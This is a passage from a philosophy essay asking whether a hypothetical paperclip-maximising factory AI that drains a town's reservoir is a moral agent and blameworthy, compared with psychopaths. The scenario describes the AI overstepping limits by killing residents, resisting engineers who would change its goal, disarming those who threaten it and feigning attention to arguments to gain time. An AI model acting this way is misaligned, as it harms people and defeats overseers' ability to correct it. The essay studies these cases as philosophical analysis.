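List admits that many people will find Dennett's approach too dependent on the interpreter. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us at least some reason to do so, though further evidence could defeat it. The paper calls for more caution about attributing conscious experience. Since intentional action seems to need only beliefs, desires and intentions, all three versions of the factory AI are probably capable of it.

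### Moral concepts

For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than repeating the right sentences. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. For example, parking beside a reservoir would be fine if the council allowed it, but poisoning the reservoir would be wrong even with the council's permission. Semler thinks that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts.

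Both the comprehending and the conscious versions of the factory AI would pass such tests by definition. Strong motivational internalists will object that an AI unmoved by moral considerations uses "wrong" to mean only "what other people call wrong."

The uncomprehending version has no moral concepts, but it must predict people, who often act on their moral beliefs. It might forecast that the residents will call it a murderer much as it forecasts rain. The better its forecasts become, the harder it is to deny that it has the concept of wrongness, at least on Semler's account. Predicting what people would call wrong in unfamiliar cases takes much the same skill as applying the word oneself.

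A system with no moral view of its own can also give accurate answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable one. Anyone testing a machine for moral concepts would therefore have to ask the same question in many forms on many occasions.

### Responsiveness to moral reasons

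Semler divides this capacity into three abilities. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against what it might do, and change its decision when they change. She gives the example of Aleks, who is walking home and could take a shorter path on which he would injure a bystander. He notices that the bystander would be hurt, counts this against the shorter path and takes the longer one. If the shorter path had been clear, he would have taken it. People can have one of these abilities without another. For example, someone may know that another person's pain counts against an act but be bad at recognizing pain in people's faces.

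What the factory AI does with the reservoir is poor evidence of whether it responds to moral reasons, since an AI that valued each life at 50,000 paperclips would also keep all the water. A better test would offer the AI two plans that yield exactly the same number of paperclips, such as cooling the machines with the town's water or with seawater. An AI that gave any weight to the residents' lives would choose seawater. An AI that gave them none would have no preference, and if it settled ties at random, it would choose seawater ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts:

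$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

The testers would have to rule out other reasons to choose seawater. If the residents might fight back or the engineers might reward good behaviour, even a pure paperclip maximiser would have a reason to spare the town.

Both the uncomprehending and the comprehending versions would treat the two plans as equal, but only the comprehending version could explain that taking the town's water is wrong. It notices the morally relevant features and can say that they count against the plan. But Semler thinks that recognising something as a reason means using it as one when evaluating possible actions, and the comprehending version uses the deaths only when answering questions about morality. It also never changes its decision on moral grounds. The conscious version does no better unless its feelings give it some concern for the residents, and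 its definition doesn't require that.

The comprehending version can work out what a decent agent would do, and it controls the valves. Someone might therefore reply that, like the murderer, it has the capacity but does not use it. However, most murderers would have held back for a moral reason in some circumstances, perhaps if they had met the victim's children. No moral fact would make the comprehending version hold back unless it also affected the number of paperclips. That looks more like an incapacity, although it comes from what the AI wants and not from any gap in what it knows.

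### Moral understanding

A person could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook that listed them and gave each a weight, without any idea why they mattered. Moral understanding requires more. Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong has six abilities. Applied to the reservoir, they are the abilities to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why taking the water is wrong;
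2. explain this in their own words;
3. conclude that taking the water is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that the residents would die of thirst;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example that it is wrong to block the only road to a hospital because patients would die;
5. give the right explanation when told that taking the water is wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told that blocking the road is wrong.

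The fourth and sixth abilities make it harder to pass with memorised answers. But an agent can fail a single case without lacking understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of language models that cannot count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The models receive text in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake reflects how they take in words more than how well they count. A model might similarly misjudge a moral case because it misread the facts.

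The comprehending and conscious versions have all six abilities, and the uncomprehending version has none, except perhaps in the sense that it can predict what people would say. None of the six requires the agent to care about the answer. Some philosophers therefore think Hills's account leaves something out. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor want a moral agent to understand the "fabric of moral life" in a holistic and richly embodied way. Semler replies that most people don't understand it that deeply either.

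### Whether an agent that feels nothing can act for moral reasons

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that an agent without feelings cannot have moral understanding or respond to moral reasons. By feeling she means sentience, which is at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable and betray their friends just as people do, but never feel empathy, guilt or pain. She argues that neither moral zombies nor algorithms could be moral agents, because "entities that do not feel cannot value" and whatever cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons.

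Semler disagrees with Véliz on nearly every point. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available for reasoning and memory. The factory AI presumably has that. But she denies that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness.

Véliz thinks that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. Semler replies that a being that had never felt pain could still know that causing pain is bad, that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain affects what they do, and that this would be enough for it to know its obligations. People know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what the octopus feels. A man can likewise understand that a woman's experience at work matters morally without having shared it, and Semler thinks that we would excuse him too easily if we denied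 this.

Véliz does not claim that people must have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have been in pain before. All the people in Semler's examples have felt something, so the examples do not rule out that a moral agent needs at least some experience. Semler concedes that her view is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, but she asks what experience would add for an agent that already knew that pain was bad. One possible answer is that people first learn that pain is bad by feeling it, and an agent without feelings would have to take our word for it. But people understand many things that they have taken on someone else's word, so this answer does not settle the matter.

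The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno similarly argues that having the concept of moral wrongness requires moral emotions. He compares an agent without such emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could say which things were red, but she would not grasp the connections between colours and moods. Semler finds it implausible that the woman lacks the concept of red altogether. The woman could also learn that blue makes people feel calm, and why.

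Véliz also thinks that an agent must feel moved by a reason in order to respond to it. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Semler agrees that feelings usually guide people's moral decisions, but points out that people sometimes act on an argument that stirs no feeling in them. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensitive moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make moral decisions worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated.

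According to Véliz, the values of an AI that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This describes the factory AI's utility function fairly accurately, so on her view the AI does not value even paperclips. Semler answers that people often want things without feeling anything. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she feels nothing in wanting it. Even if Thea wants the marker only as a means to something she would enjoy, such as sharing what she knows, Semler doubts that this enjoyment is part of the desire, since Thea does not feel it while she is looking for the marker.

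A closely related objection concerns moral motivation. Véliz accepts Hume's theory of motivation and takes it to mean that a moral agent must have feelings. But many present-day followers of Hume define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by how it feels. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people do everything for their own pleasure. If people sometimes help others for the others' sake, an unfeeling agent might do so too. It might even have fewer selfish desires, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. But someone who does not act for pleasure may still act out of felt concern, so the reply that desires need not involve feelings seems stronger.

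Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a program that targets vulnerable people for expensive, low-quality colleges cannot quit for more ethical work. Language models now regularly refuse requests on moral grounds, and users sometimes argue them out of refusing. Véliz could reply that the models still do not care about the moral reasons they give.

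Her point does hold for the factory AI, since no argument about the town would change its goal. She rejects the suggestion that a more intelligent algorithm would be a moral agent, partly by citing the orthogonality thesis. She says that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest, but that intelligence alone need not give it any such desire. If she is right, the factory AI's problem is that it lacks moral desires, and giving it feelings would help only if those feelings gave it moral desires.

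Véliz also worries that blaming a robot might let its designers escape responsibility, and argues that locking it in a cell would be only for show, because freedom means nothing to it. Semler grants that praise intended to make an agent happy would be pointless if the agent could not be happy, but thinks that the agent could still deserve praise. She admits that she will not convince philosophers who, like P. F. Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. The worry about designers is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines in public, but it does not show that machines cannot be moral agents. Two people can both be to blame for the same death, and in principle a machine and its designer could be too.

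Companies and governments are a difficult case for Véliz. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins says philosophers of group agency standardly hold that groups can be blameworthy in their own right without being sentient. If that view is right, blameworthiness does not require sentience. Véliz could reply that a company's members supply the feelings, which is partly why Semler avoids relying on groups. Collins also argues that the best case for blaming groups casts doubt on the usual view that they have no moral rights. If the same applied to machines, people who wanted to blame the factory AI might have to consider whether they could wrong it.

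Semler's argument is only about moral agency, and she leaves open whether anyone could wrong an agent without experiences. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent works that defend artificial welfare, moral standing or personhood without consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the debate about moral agency. One holds that a sufficiently complex system could have the relevant capacities. The other holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

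Even if Véliz is right, the conscious version of the factory AI may not be a moral agent. She says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions such as compassion and guilt may also be necessary. She needs to allow for this because psychopaths, whom she does not consider full moral agents, can feel pleasure and pain. A machine that felt only delight at each new paperclip would have no experience of pain and no compassion.

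### Mind-less morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give an account of moral agency that requires neither feelings nor a mind, which they call "mind-less morality". On this account, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The factory AI is interactive because it responds when someone turns a valve, and autonomous because it can also change its state without being prompted, for instance by starting a night shift. It is adaptable because it can change its own operating rules, as when it learns a better way to cool the machines.

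Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The residents see a factory that keeps changing its methods. A programmer who can read all the code may see one fixed procedure that doesn't adapt. Floridi and Sanders would say that the factory AI is an agent at the residents' level of abstraction but may not be one at the programmer's.

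They then define good and evil by a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any of them violates it. Suppose each of the town's 10,000 residents needs 50 litres of water a day, and $w_t$ is the number of litres that the factory AI leaves for the town on day $t$. The AI is good if

$$w_t \geq 500{,}000 \text{ for every day } t$$

and evil if it leaves less on even one day. This makes it easy to tell whether the AI is a moral agent and whether it is evil, and nobody has to ask what it understands. All three versions of the factory AI are moral agents on this account, and all three are evil. But Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, so the result does not mean that anyone should blame them. According to Véliz, they think that an agent is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states.

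The usual objection to calling something a moral agent when it cannot be held responsible is that this changes what "moral agent" means. Véliz argues that morality is about evaluating agents, so there is no point in identifying a moral agent that we cannot hold responsible. Semler calls definitions that allow this "highly revisionary". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, that does not raise questions of responsibility.

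The objection seems right about blame. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals can be moral agents, so a tiger that killed someone could count as evil. By the threshold above, an AI that left one litre too little on a single day would be evil, and an AI that left the water alone only because it had no use for it would be good. Floridi and Sanders could reply that they never meant to say who deserves blame. Their test might help an engineer decide which programs to shut down without the difficulty of finding out what goes on inside them.

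Semler's thesis separates wrongdoing from responsibility less radically, by distinguishing agents whose acts can be morally wrong from fully fledged moral agents, who can also be responsible for what they do. This conflicts with Mason's view, which ties wrongness to blame. If Semler is right, the town's residents might correctly say that an AI had wronged them even if nobody could blame it.

### Whether language models choose anything

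Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible because they do not choose what they write. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Suppose a model that runs a waterworks has written "We should" and gives "share" a probability of 0.6 and "keep" 0.4. If the procedure samples directly from these probabilities, the model will keep the water about four times in ten. Keshet thinks this randomness only makes the outcome uncertain and does not make the model its author, though the process may look like choosing between alternatives.

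His argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their actions as their own.
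5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second step by comparing a person with a thermometer. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog, and it means something to you. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like thermometers in this respect. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

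List takes a more favourable view of what AI could be. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. An adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by language models and found that generative AI meets all three conditions. List does not claim that any current system has free will.

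List also recalls Dennett's remark that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. This is a problem for Keshet, who finds no choice in how a model produces tokens, because someone who looked only at how brain cells fire would find no choice there either. Keshet replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what evidence could show that a machine's thoughts mean something to it. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise argue that facts about how language models came to behave as they do cannot decisively show that the models have no minds.

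Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in their training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Its answers therefore reflect more than patterns in human writing, though this does not make the model their author.

The factory AI meets some of Keshet's conditions better than language models do. It does not choose at random, except perhaps to break ties, and it pursues the same goal in every situation. It also notices when a plan is failing and corrects it, much as a person who has made a commitment does. Keshet could still deny that paperclips mean anything to the AI.

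An AI that always takes the highest-scoring plan may still have real alternatives. List discusses a similar case, in which Martin Luther allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. List thinks Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The factory AI could likewise have opened the valves, but only by giving up paperclips. If that is enough for free will, all three versions have it. But none of List's conditions mentions morality, so an agent could meet them all without having any idea of right and wrong.

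### The three versions compared

| Capacity | Uncomprehending version | Comprehending version | Conscious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Yes, on most theories | Yes, on most theories | Yes, on most theories |
| Moral concepts | No | Yes, unless they require moral emotions or motivation | Yes, unless they require moral emotions or motivation |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | No | Only in part: it notices them but does not act on them | Only in part, unless its feelings include concern for people |
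| Moral understanding | No | Yes for Semler, no for Véliz | Yes for Semler, possibly for Véliz |

The comprehending version is not responsive enough to moral reasons, even if Semler is right that feelings are unnecessary. In her example, an unfeeling agent acts for a moral reason when it helps a stranger because it wants to do what is right. The comprehending version knows what is right as well as that agent does, but has no desire to do it.

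## Blaming an agent that moral reasons cannot move

Some people also seem to know what morality requires without caring about it. Psychopaths typically lack empathy and remorse, lie easily and use others for their own ends. Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that they make up less than one per cent of the population but commit a very large fraction of violent crime.

Criminal courts hold psychopaths responsible, and sometimes sentence them more harshly because of the diagnosis. Many philosophers would excuse them, including Baxter in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, who nevertheless admits to having trouble finding a clear intuition and thinks most people do too. If psychopaths deserve blame, the comprehending version of the factory AI may deserve it too, provided the two are alike in the ways that matter.

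### What psychopaths understand about morality

Much of the evidence comes from a test that psychologists first gave to children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even then. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the test to a small group of psychopaths in prison, who failed to draw the distinction. Oddly, they insisted that even talking in class would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair thought they wanted to look reformed in the hope of early release.

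In 2012 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then sorted the list as reliably as anyone else. In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), Levy objects that the new test asked what most people would think, so someone could pass it by knowing how others use moral words. He adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers.

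To find a reaction that prisoners could not easily fake, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tested whether words such as "murder" automatically triggered a negative response in under a second. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores had this response. In those with high scores it was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. However, a missing reaction need not mean a missing understanding, since a judge who has heard hundreds of murder cases might also stop reacting to the word. Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, find that the evidence does not settle whether psychopaths are unable to see what makes an act wrong, or see it and don't care.

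The factory AI differs from real psychopaths in several other ways. Psychopaths tend to plan badly. Levy cites a prisoner who intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect but had no qualifications for any of them. Godman and Jefferson mention an argument by Paul Litton that psychopaths reason poorly in general, which might partly excuse them but could not excuse an AI that plans superbly. Psychopaths also care about what happens to them, whereas the AI would scrap itself for more paperclips. Some of them enjoy hurting people, while the AI gains nothing from the deaths. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and some children with psychopathic traits improve when their parents learn to respond to them more consistently, but the AI is completely indifferent.

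The comprehending version is therefore closer to the psychopath in philosophers' examples, who reasons well about everything else but cannot treat anyone's pain as a reason to stop. Having feelings may not make the conscious version any more responsive to moral reasons. Levy quotes a rapist who knew that his victims were frightened but did not really understand their fear, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant.

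### Attributability and accountability

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes two "faces" of responsibility. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is responsible for an action in the attributability sense if it expresses who they are and what they value, and in the accountability sense if others can fairly sanction them for it. Suppose a man whose family taught him to despise outsiders robs one. The robbery may express his values perfectly, but whether people can fairly hold it against him may also depend on whether he ever had a real chance to learn better.

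Watson thinks that psychopaths are responsible in the attributability sense, because they reflect on what they do and stand behind it. He calls them "not just dangerous but cruel". But he denies that they are accountable, because they cannot recognise other people as entitled to make demands on them. Sinnott-Armstrong shares this view, which is common, but *Competence, Attributability, and Blame* argues that psychopaths lack even attributability, at least of the kind that criminal law requires.

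The factory AI takes the reservoir to pursue its only goal, without any lapse or conflicting desire. If that goal really is its own, the act seems fully attributable to it. It is less clear which trait the act expresses. Watson imagines a creature called Psychlops, whose every practical judgement concerns what is tasty and how to get it. If Psychlops eats a man, its behaviour implies that the man's death does not matter, but Watson considers it too simple to be malicious and calls it merely ferocious. Human psychopaths are different, he thinks, because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can oppose our aims as such. The AI has far more skill than any psychopath, but its values are as narrow as Psychlops's, and it opposes people's aims only when they get in its way. On Watson's view, the town can probably attribute complete indifference to it, but not cruelty.

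### Resentment and the objective attitude

The idea that accountability involves demands goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson starts from how much we care what other people's actions show about their attitude towards us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. Strawson calls responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They rest on a demand that other people show us some goodwill or at least some regard. Moral indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf. Most of us would feel it about the town, since no residents would be left to feel resentment themselves.

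Two kinds of plea, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions, can weaken these attitudes. Excuses, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", suggest that the agent did not lack regard for us after all. The factory AI has no excuse, because it predicted the deaths and nobody forced it to act. Exemptions, such as "he's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", suggest that we cannot make the usual demand of this agent.

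We tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward people who are exempt. We see them as people to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. We may fear or pity them without resenting them, and we can fight or negotiate with them, but we cannot quarrel or reason with them.

This fits the factory AI quite well. The town could offer it a shipment of steel in return for some of the water, and it would honour the bargain for as long as that served its goal. People could even reason with it about means, for instance by showing that the water would corrode its machines. But no moral argument would stop it from pumping the water, even though it would understand the argument and might improve it.

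Strawson thinks that we could never adopt the objective attitude towards everybody, because we would lose nearly all human relationships. We would lose very little by adopting it towards one machine, but that does not show that the machine is exempt from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that some readers take Strawson to mean that there are no facts about responsibility apart from our practice of holding one another responsible. On that reading, we could not criticize a society for resenting its machines. R. Jay Wallace avoids this result by arguing that holding one another responsible commits us to fairness, so we can ask whether it is fair to blame a particular agent.

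### The case for excuse

Baxter gives the argument from fairness in a short form:

1. Persons are not responsible for failing to act on reasons that they cannot recognise as reasons.
2. Psychopaths cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's interests, needs and concerns.
3. So psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on those reasons.

Baxter grants that a lack of concern does not excuse anyone by itself, since otherwise every callous person would be excused. On this view, psychopaths have an excuse because they cannot see other people as valuable. It is debatable whether the comprehending version of the AI has the same excuse. It can say that the residents' deaths count heavily against its plan, but it never uses them as a reason when choosing what to do.

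Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, requires two abilities, so his account handles this case more easily. A responsible agent must be able to recognise wrongdoing and also be able to act on that recognition. Without both, the agent has no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Brink expresses the connection with blame as

$$P \propto D = W \times R$$

where $P$ is the blame or punishment that is due, $D$ is what the agent deserves, $W$ is how seriously wrong the act was, and $R$ is how responsible the agent was for it. Killing 10,000 people makes $W$ enormous. But if $R$ is zero, so is $D$, and the size of the massacre makes no difference.

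Brink says that the ability to respond to reasons comes in degrees. Responsibility can't require someone to respond every time there is good reason to, because then no wrongdoer would ever be responsible. Responding in just one extreme situation is too little, so he asks for something in between, which he describes as responding regularly. The comprehending version always recognises wrongdoing but has never held back because of it, so it fails to meet even the weakest standard for acting on what it recognises.

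Still, the people whom Brink describes as impaired in this way are trying to do what they think best. They include agoraphobics, people with severe depression, and Phineas Gage, a railway worker who could no longer stick to his own decisions after an iron bar went through his skull. The AI has no such struggle, and in that respect it looks more like a wilful wrongdoer, whom Brink would not excuse. He is also sceptical about excusing psychopaths, because the science is unsettled. That doubt does not apply to the factory AI, because the story's premise is that moral reasons cannot move it.

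Another argument for excusing the AI starts from the idea that blame is a form of communication. Watson argued in 1987 that blaming someone expresses a moral demand, which makes sense only if they can understand it. Michael McKenna compares blame to a conversation in which someone does wrong, another person blames them, and the wrongdoer replies, perhaps with an apology. The uncomprehending version of the AI could not take part in this conversation. The comprehending version would understand the demand and could write a moving apology if it thought this would get it more steel. So defenders of the argument have to say that understanding is not enough. They might say that people who blame a wrongdoer are asking for remorse, which the machine could not feel. This seems right, but some hardened human criminals cannot feel remorse either, and most people are willing to blame them.

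### Levy's argument from content

Levy thinks our reaction to an act should depend on its moral content, that is, on what the agent intended and which relevant facts the agent took into account. An act has more moral content if the agent knew of moral reasons and disregarded them than if the agent never registered them.

Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows the rules of a foreign community but does not accept them. He then imagines a psychopath in a society whose members believe that everyone must help to recapture escaped slaves. If the psychopath does not bother to help, we should not condemn him, since he ignores no genuine moral reason. Breaking a rule against killing looks the same to the psychopath, because he is again ignoring something that other people treat as binding. Levy concludes that the psychopath's ignorance excuses him in both cases, at least from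 full blame.

The comprehending version resembles the anthropologist, except that she says only what the locals think is wrong, while the AI says that killing *is* wrong. If the AI believes this, it knows of a moral reason and disregards it, which makes it more blameworthy than a psychopath on Levy's own scale. Levy would probably deny that the AI believes it, since he thinks belief takes more than tracking how others talk. He predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain by lying would deny that some moral rules bind them. But if moral rules do bind the AI, then by definition it would say so when asked, and it is hard to think of another question whose answer would show whether it meant it.

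Levy also argues that some psychopaths cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. He thinks killing a person is especially bad because it cuts short their plans and projects. Psychopaths who are "stuck in the present", unable to imagine their own past and future vividly, may not grasp what it is to have such plans. He quotes one who felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Godman and Jefferson reply that a psychopath who resents harm to himself should be able to understand that others can suffer it too.

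Whether or not this second argument excuses psychopaths, it does little to excuse the factory AI, which plans decades ahead and knows which residents are saving for a house. Levy himself suggests it may not apply to the more capable psychopaths, who pursue long-term plans successfully.

### The case for blame

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert deny that blame requires any ability to respond to moral reasons. In their view, someone is accountable for an act if it is attributable to them and reflects objectionable attitudes towards other people, even if they had a terrible upbringing or could not have seen that they were doing wrong.

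Talbert argues that someone who knowingly injures you for the sake of his own goals has implicitly judged that your injury is no reason to stop, and that you can reasonably resent this judgement even if he has no moral concepts. He imagines two people who do this with the same motives, foreseeing the same injury, and without considering whether it is justified. The first could have realised that it was wrong, but the second is a psychopath who could not. Talbert doubts that an ability the first person never used could make only that person blameworthy.

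Dana Nelkin replies that lacking respect for someone differs from disrespecting them. A psychopath fails to respect his victims, but she thinks disrespect involves a kind of indifference that is possible only for someone who is aware of a moral fact and still does not care. Talbert answers that her view would require actual moral awareness, not just the capacity for it, so many ordinary wrongdoers who act without thinking would escape serious blame.

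Whatever this exchange shows about psychopaths, the comprehending version of the AI seems to be exactly the agent that Nelkin describes. If it is aware that killing is wrong and still does not care, her reason for excusing psychopaths is a reason to blame it. Someone who wants to excuse it must either deny that it has real moral awareness or insist, like Brink, that awareness without the ability to act on it is not enough for blame.

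Philosophers also disagree about what resentment involves. Peter Graham thinks that to resent someone is to believe they violated a moral requirement of respect, which could be true of the factory AI. Gideon Rosen thinks resentment also includes the thought that they deserve to suffer, and he considers it unfair to think this of an agent that could not respond to the reasons against its act. Jada Strabbing thinks resentment includes the thought that the agent could have acted with a better will, which the AI could not have done while wanting only paperclips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a compromise in which there may be more than one kind of resentment. It might then be appropriate to feel a simple kind toward the AI, one that attributes only ill will to it. But a machine that has no feelings about the town may not have ill will either.

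### Whether the AI judges that lives count for nothing

Talbert's argument requires a judgement about the victims, and it is not obvious that the factory AI makes one. If $C$ is the number of paperclips and $L$ the number of lives saved, engineers could write its utility function in either of two ways:

$$U_1 = C \qquad\qquad U_2 = C + 0 \times L$$

The first does not mention lives, while the second explicitly gives them a weight of zero. Each outcome gets the same score under both, so the AI would behave identically with either. It would be strange if the AI were contemptuous with one and innocent with the other.

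Talbert thinks that an agent can make such a judgement implicitly, by foreseeing a harm and not treating it as a reason to refrain, so he does not need an explicit zero. This distinguishes the factory AI from a chess program, which does nothing for the hungry but has no representation of them. The AI foresees the deaths and takes them into account in its planning, as a builder takes account of wet ground.

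Even so, it may be a stretch to call this a judgement about what matters. The comprehending version says that the residents' lives matter a great deal. When a person says this and kills anyway, we suspect hypocrisy or weakness of will, but the AI is neither pretending nor failing to act on a better intention. Scanlon is interested in attitudes that depend on our judgements about reasons. A rational person who fears a dog will normally stop fearing it once they learn it is harmless, but someone can stay hungry while knowing they have no reason to eat. The AI's desire for paperclips looks more like hunger, because the AI could agree that another 900 million paperclips are not worth a single life and still want them just as much.

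If that description is right, Scanlon's approach supports blame less clearly than it first appears to, because the AI's goal does not express a view about what is worth having. A defender of blame can answer that an agent's actions show what it really counts as a reason, whatever it says. This answer is plausible for people, whose words and actions come from the same confused mix of motives, but more doubtful for a machine in which the part that answers moral questions may have no influence on the part that chooses plans.

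### What blame could be for

Some philosophers justify blame partly by its effects. Godman and Jefferson argue that, even if we cannot tell whether psychopaths deserve blame, holding them accountable may do some good.

Blame might be useful because it changes the wrongdoer. Godman and Jefferson cite programmes that teach parents to show approval and disapproval clearly and consistently, after which children with psychopathic traits behaved somewhat better. Blaming the factory AI would not change it in this way, because the AI already knows that people disapprove, and why. Engineers might be able to change its goal, but it would resist them.

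Deterrence is more promising. The legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks that only fear of punishment gives a psychopath reason to respect other people's rights. The AI need not fear anything to respond to a threat. In the drought example, it could make 900 million paperclips by keeping all the water or 500 million by sharing it. Suppose people threaten to melt everything it makes if it refuses to share, and it thinks that they would succeed with probability $p$. It will share only if

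$$900(1-p) < 500, \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{4}{9}$$

So the threat must be at least 44% likely to succeed, and the AI has a strong reason to lower those odds by disarming whoever makes it. Threatening the AI in this way is more bargaining than blame. The AI values all paperclips equally, so a threat to melt a blameless stationer's stock would move it as much as a threat to its own, if the stock were large enough. Critics similarly object that if blame is justified only by its effects, then in exceptional cases it may be justified to blame people known to be innocent.

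Protection does not require blame either. Sinnott-Armstrong would have courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or something similar, and then confine them securely for treatment. Godman and Jefferson cite a review which found that offenders with high psychopathy scores were three times as likely as others to reoffend, and four times as likely to do so violently. Morse worries that detaining people based on such predictions would confine some who would never have reoffended. Switching off a machine that feels nothing raises this worry much less, if at all. People could do it to protect themselves, just as they might shoot a tiger that has started to hunt villagers.

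Godman and Jefferson add that we rarely know how severe someone's psychopathy is, so in everyday life it is better to err towards holding people accountable. People facing an unfamiliar AI would also be unsure whether moral reasons could move it, and they would lose little by trying an argument. But relying on the argument could be fatal, because a capable maximiser would pretend to listen for as long as the delay helped it.

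The remaining view, held by Talbert and Smith among others, is that blame is a way of protesting against how someone has treated people. Such a protest can be legitimate even if the wrongdoer will never understand it. Godman and Jefferson point out that when we blame a psychopath, we also reaffirm to one another what we will not accept. They suggest that we might do this by condemning the behaviour without taking a position on whether the person is to blame. People outside the town could condemn the taking of the reservoir in the same way. The AI would take note only if the protest threatened production, but the condemnation would also reach anyone thinking of building a similar machine.

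## Goals the agent did not choose, and the responsibility of its makers

Another possible excuse for the factory AI is that it never chose to want paperclips. Its makers gave it that goal, on purpose or by accident, before it could have any view on the matter. It could not have wanted anything else, and an AI that wants only paperclips would never have left the reservoir alone. People make a similar plea for criminals who had violent parents. The plea also suggests that the blame may lie with whoever gave the AI its goal.

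Part of the plea is that the AI had no alternative. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that this does not by itself excuse anyone. In his example, Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, Black is ready to manipulate him into shooting if he hesitates, but Jones does not hesitate and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Engineers might fit the factory AI with a monitor that would restore its goal if the goal began to change. If the goal never changes, the monitor never intervenes and has nothing to do with the deaths.

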